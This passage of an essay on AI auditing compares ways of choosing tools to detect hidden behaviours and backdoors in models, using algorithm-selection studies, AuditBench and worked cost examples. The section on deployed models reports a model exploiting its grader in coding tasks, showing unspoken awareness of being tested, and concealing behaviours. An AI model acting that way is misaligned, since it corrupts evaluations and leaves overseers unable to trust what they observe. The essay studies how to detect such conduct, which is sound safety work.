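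If all four are true, an auditor who follows the map should do better on average than one who always uses the single best tool.

The AuditBench agent found some behaviours easily with one tool and never with another, which is good evidence that the best tool varies. The evidence that features predict the best tool is weaker. Even an accurate map of past cases, built from good features, would be useless to an auditor who could not place the new model on it, or whose new model did not follow the old pattern.

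### What the auditor can know beforehand

Some features are easy to find out. An auditor with access to the weights knows the model's size and architecture, whether a reference model is available for comparison, and how many labelled examples there are.

A behaviour's training history is harder to establish, even for the developer, which has records of its training data and methods. If the behaviour arose by accident, nobody knows which part of the training caused it. It is also hard to judge how strongly a model is concealing a behaviour, because a model that conceals it well looks much like one with nothing to conceal.

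A map is much easier to use for checking specific suspicions than for a general search. In a targeted audit, the auditor suspects, for example, that the model favours its developer's products or contains a backdoor, and can look up which tools have found similar behaviours before. In an open-ended audit, the auditor doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look up.

An auditor can estimate other features through preliminary tests. A few hundred questions would give some idea of how truthful the model's explanations are, at least on ordinary subjects. These tests take time away from the audit. Optimisation researchers face the same trade-off, because they measure a problem's features by evaluating some of its possible solutions. *On the Influence of the Feature Computation Budget on Per-Instance Algorithm Selection* (2026) counts these evaluations as part of the total budget and varies the number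 from 5 to 250 per dimension. For a problem with ten dimensions, that means 50 to 2,500 evaluations before the search begins.

Sometimes the measurement that predicts whether a method will work is also the method's first step. To compute the signal-to-noise ratio that predicts how well steering will work, an auditor needs the same pairs of examples that go into the steering vector. Checking the ratio therefore adds almost no work, and the auditor can drop steering early if the ratio is low.

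### Testing a map on new groups

To find out whether a pattern holds for new models, researchers have to test the map on models that differ from the old ones in the ways the next model might. A random split of the data usually doesn't provide such a test.

AuditBench illustrates the problem because each of its 14 behaviours appears in four models. Suppose each behaviour has one best tool out of four, assigned at random. If researchers hold out one model at a time, the training data still includes three models with the same behaviour, so a selector can memorise the best tool for each behaviour and always be right. On a new behaviour, it would be right only a quarter of the time.

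Researchers should therefore hold out whole groups, and choose the groups to match the claim they want to make:

- To test a new behaviour, they would build the map from the 52 models with the other 13 behaviours and test it on the remaining four. They could repeat this 14 times.
- To test a new training method, they would build the map from 42 models and test it on the 14 trained in the remaining way. AuditBench allows only four such tests.
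- To test a model that is new in both respects, they would have to leave out every model that shares its behaviour or its training method, leaving 39.
- To test a new base model, they would need other data, because AuditBench has only one.

They would also need to choose the features and draw the map without the held-out group.

Petelin and Cenikj (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, measured how misleading the easier test can be. They used a popular benchmark of 24 mathematical functions, with 15 shifted or otherwise altered versions of each, and trained selectors to rank five optimisation algorithms. They compared standard features of the functions with two sets that should be useless on a new function: arbitrary statistics, such as the average sine of the function's values, and a single label identifying the function among the 24.

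The table shows the share of algorithm pairs that each selector ranked in the wrong order when versions of every function appeared in both the training and test data.

| Information used | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| None, random order | about 50% |
| Average rank of each algorithm | about 30% |
| Arbitrary statistics | about 13% |
| Standard features | about 10% |
| Label of the function | about 5% |

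The label did best because it let the selector look up how the algorithms had ranked on other versions of the same function. When Petelin and Cenikj held out whole functions instead, every selector except the random one did about equally well. The standard features also lost their advantage and did no better than each algorithm's average rank.

Holding out whole groups can be too strict a test. The 24 functions are quite different from each other, and a new problem in practice may be more like an old one than these functions are like each other. Hidden behaviours may be similar in this way, since a new kind of flattery could have much in common with an old one. But researchers would need evidence of that similarity before relying on the more favourable result from a less strict test.

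### Selectors on new collections of problems

A harder test is to train a selector on one collection of problems and use it on another. Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, ran this test on two artificial benchmarks and two sets of practical problems, planning robot movements and drone routes. They trained selectors to choose among eight algorithms and compared the selectors with a baseline that used only each algorithm's average performance in the training collection.

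On the six-dimensional problems, the selectors mostly failed to beat the baseline on new collections. The one large exception was a selector trained on one of the artificial benchmarks, which beat the baseline on drone routes by as much as 0.8, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the worst algorithm and 1 means always choosing the best. The baseline must have scored 0.2 or less in that case, so part of the gain came from how badly the default choice carried over to drone routes. An auditor who uses the winner of one benchmark as a default on a very different model runs the same risk.

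Transfer succeeded for some other combinations, especially with more dimensions, but the pattern was irregular. Selectors trained on a collection with a clear overall winner typically just learned to favour that algorithm. A selector trained on AuditBench might likewise learn to recommend scaffolded user sampling for almost everything.

When Cenikj and colleagues trained on all four collections together, every selector beat the baseline. They conclude that researchers should train on more varied data. This seems sensible, but the experiment's test problems came from the same four collections, so the result doesn't show that the selectors would work on a fifth.

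*MA-BBOB* (2023) reports that selectors failed on problems much closer to the ones they were trained on. It creates new problems by blending functions from a standard benchmark. Selectors trained on the original functions did worse on the blends than the single best algorithm.

These results fit the advice in *Benchmarking in Optimization* by Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020), which repeats an earlier recommendation to be cautious about generalising to other problems and "very cautious" about generalising to other classes of problem. They add that researchers should always say when they are extrapolating.

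### Features that the tools ignore

A selector can fail on new cases because it has learned from properties that make no difference to the methods. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) devised a test for this in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. Some optimisation algorithms use only the ranking of solutions, so changing the values of three solutions from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 4 and 9 has no effect on what such an algorithm does next. But it changes many of the features that selectors use.

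Tanaka and colleagues trained a model to predict how often one of these algorithms would beat another. Its R² was 0.85 on ordinary test problems. They then stretched the problems' values without changing their order. This left the correct answers unchanged, but the model's R² fell to 0.23. A model that used only features unaffected by stretching had an R² of 0.45 on both versions. Much of the first model's apparent accuracy therefore came from information that the algorithms never use.

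Computing the features from the order of the values solved the problem for these algorithms, giving an R² of 0.66 on both versions. On the ordinary test problems alone, this approach looked like the worst of those compared. Adding stretched problems to the training data improved predictions on stretched problems for every group of algorithms, but reduced R² on the ordinary ones by up to 0.31.

Researchers could test a selector of audit tools in a similar way. In many networks, doubling the weights that lead into a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves every output unchanged. This would change the average size of the weights but not the results of a black-box tool. If the selector changed its prediction for that tool, it would be relying on something irrelevant. The test would be less informative for white-box tools, because the change might affect their results.

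### From model organisms to deployed models

The models that matter most differ from model organisms in several ways. They are often larger, they have gone through a company's full training, and any hidden behaviour probably arose by accident. No existing benchmark lets researchers hold out all these differences together, because nobody knows the complete list of hidden behaviours in a deployed model.

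Developers use interpretability tools on such models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives an example. According to a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), the card reports that in coding tasks with a high risk of cheating the grader, the model showed signs of knowing that it was being graded in about 24% of training episodes and actively exploited this in 6%. The model almost never mentioned the grading, so its awareness was visible only through interpretability tools. This awareness changed how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but did not affect the code itself.

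The earlier audit of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, used similar tools. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of that work, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on activations about two-thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic used gradients to identify the units that most affected the model's behaviour. Some units represented concepts such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that researchers also looked for unspoken awareness of being tested, then suppressed it to see whether the model behaved differently.

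Sparse autoencoders did poorly on Pando and AuditBench, which seems to conflict with these findings, but Anthropic was asking a different question. Checking whether a concept such as "being tested" is active doesn't require reconstructing a decision rule, as Pando does. AuditBench also differs, because its models' hidden habits appear in their answers, while a model's unspoken awareness of being tested may not. A map built from either benchmark would be little help in choosing a tool for this kind of question.

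The audits alone can't fill the gap in the map. They show that a tool found something, but nobody can calculate how often it missed something. To compare tools, researchers would also have to use each one on the same question.

Researchers can partially check a tool without a planted answer by suppressing a concept. If the tool indicates that the model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, they can suppress that awareness and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppressing an unrelated concept by the same amount would help as a control, because any disturbance might change the behaviour.

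A developer could also plant known behaviours in copies of the model it wants to audit, ideally during normal training, and give the copies to auditors who don't know what was planted. The map would then include cases with the right size, architecture and general training, and would only have to generalise to new behaviours. This would be expensive for a large model, and an outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation. The results also wouldn't show whether accidental behaviours are harder to find than planted ones.

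### One tool or several

So far, we have assumed that the auditor must choose a single tool. Running several takes more resources but may find more problems, and the better choice depends on how serious it would be to miss a problem.

Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden problem. Half of these problems are bad habits and half are backdoors. Tool A finds 90% of the habits and 30% of the backdoors, while tool B finds 20% of the habits and 80% of the backdoors. Each tool costs $10,000 to run, and a missed problem costs $1 million. For simplicity, assume that the auditor can confirm any true finding, that false alarms cost nothing, and that the tools succeed or fail independently on problems of the same kind.

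The auditor uses a map to predict whether any problem in the model will be a habit or a backdoor, then runs the matching tool. The costs in the table are averages per model.

| Strategy | Problems found | Cost of tools | Cost of missed problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tool A | 60% | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Map that is right 75% of the time | 70% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
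| Map that is always right | 85% | $10,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Both tools | 89% | $20,000 | $11,000 | $31,000 |

The map that is right 75% of the time is a clear improvement on always using tool A, but running both tools is better still. More generally, if the map is right with probability s for both kinds of problem, it finds a share of 0.25 + 0.6s of the problems, and the total cost in thousands of dollars is

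10 + 100 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.6s) = 85 − 60s.

The map beats tool A if s is above 58%, but it beats running both tools only if s is above 90%. Running both tools would cost $35,000 in total and find 85% of the problems, the same as a perfect map, even if the problems they found overlapped as much as possible.

Running both tools is worth the extra $10,000 only if a missed problem costs more than about $530,000. Using both finds 19 percentage points more of the problems than the 75% map does, which on average saves 0.1 × 0.19 = 1.9% of the cost of a missed problem. A serious missed problem in a large model with many users could easily cost more than $530,000, but for a routine check of a small internal model, one tool may be enough.

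Assuming that the auditor recognises every true finding favours running both tools. But extra tools can distract the auditor, as they sometimes did in AuditBench. If conflicting reports led the auditor to dismiss one in five true findings, running both tools would find only 71% of the problems and the total cost would rise to about $49,000, so the map would be the better choice. Having separate investigators use the tools and confirm their own findings might avoid this, but it would cost more.

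A map can be useful even to an auditor who runs every tool, because it helps to interpret a result of "nothing found". Suppose the auditor is checking for a bad habit and thinks that there is a 10% chance the model has one. If tool A finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%.

If the auditor is instead checking for a backdoor, and the chance of one is also 10% before the test, the same result from tool A lowers that chance only to 7.2%, because the tool misses 70% of backdoors. Without a map, the auditor might find both results equally reassuring.

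### When a map should give no recommendation

A selector can always produce an answer, even for a model unlike any in its training data, but it should give no recommendation in at least four situations.

One is when the new case is far from all past ones. Researchers should measure the distance using all features, not just the map's two coordinates. A case can also fall inside the map's boundary but in an area where nobody has tested models.

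Another is when the auditor doesn't know the value of an important feature, such as the training method, and its plausible values would lead the auditor to choose different tools.

The past cases may also be too few or too mixed to show which tool is better. Suppose one tool beat another on five of the seven most similar models. If the two were equally good, the first would still do at least this well 23% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for preferring it.

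Finally, the audit question may be new. Even if the model is familiar, many past cases about hidden habits don't justify recommending a tool for detecting unspoken awareness of being tested.

A mediocre map can be worth using if it gives no recommendation in these situations. In the cost example, the map that was right 75% of the time was worse than running both tools. Suppose that it is right 95% of the time on the half of the models that resemble past cases, and 55% of the time on the other half. Following the map on the familiar half costs an average of $28,000 per model, and running both tools on the unfamiliar half costs $31,000 per model. The overall average is $29,500, which is less than the cost of using either strategy on every model. This saving depends on knowing which models the map is reliable for, which researchers can establish only by testing it on groups of models they left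 out when building it.
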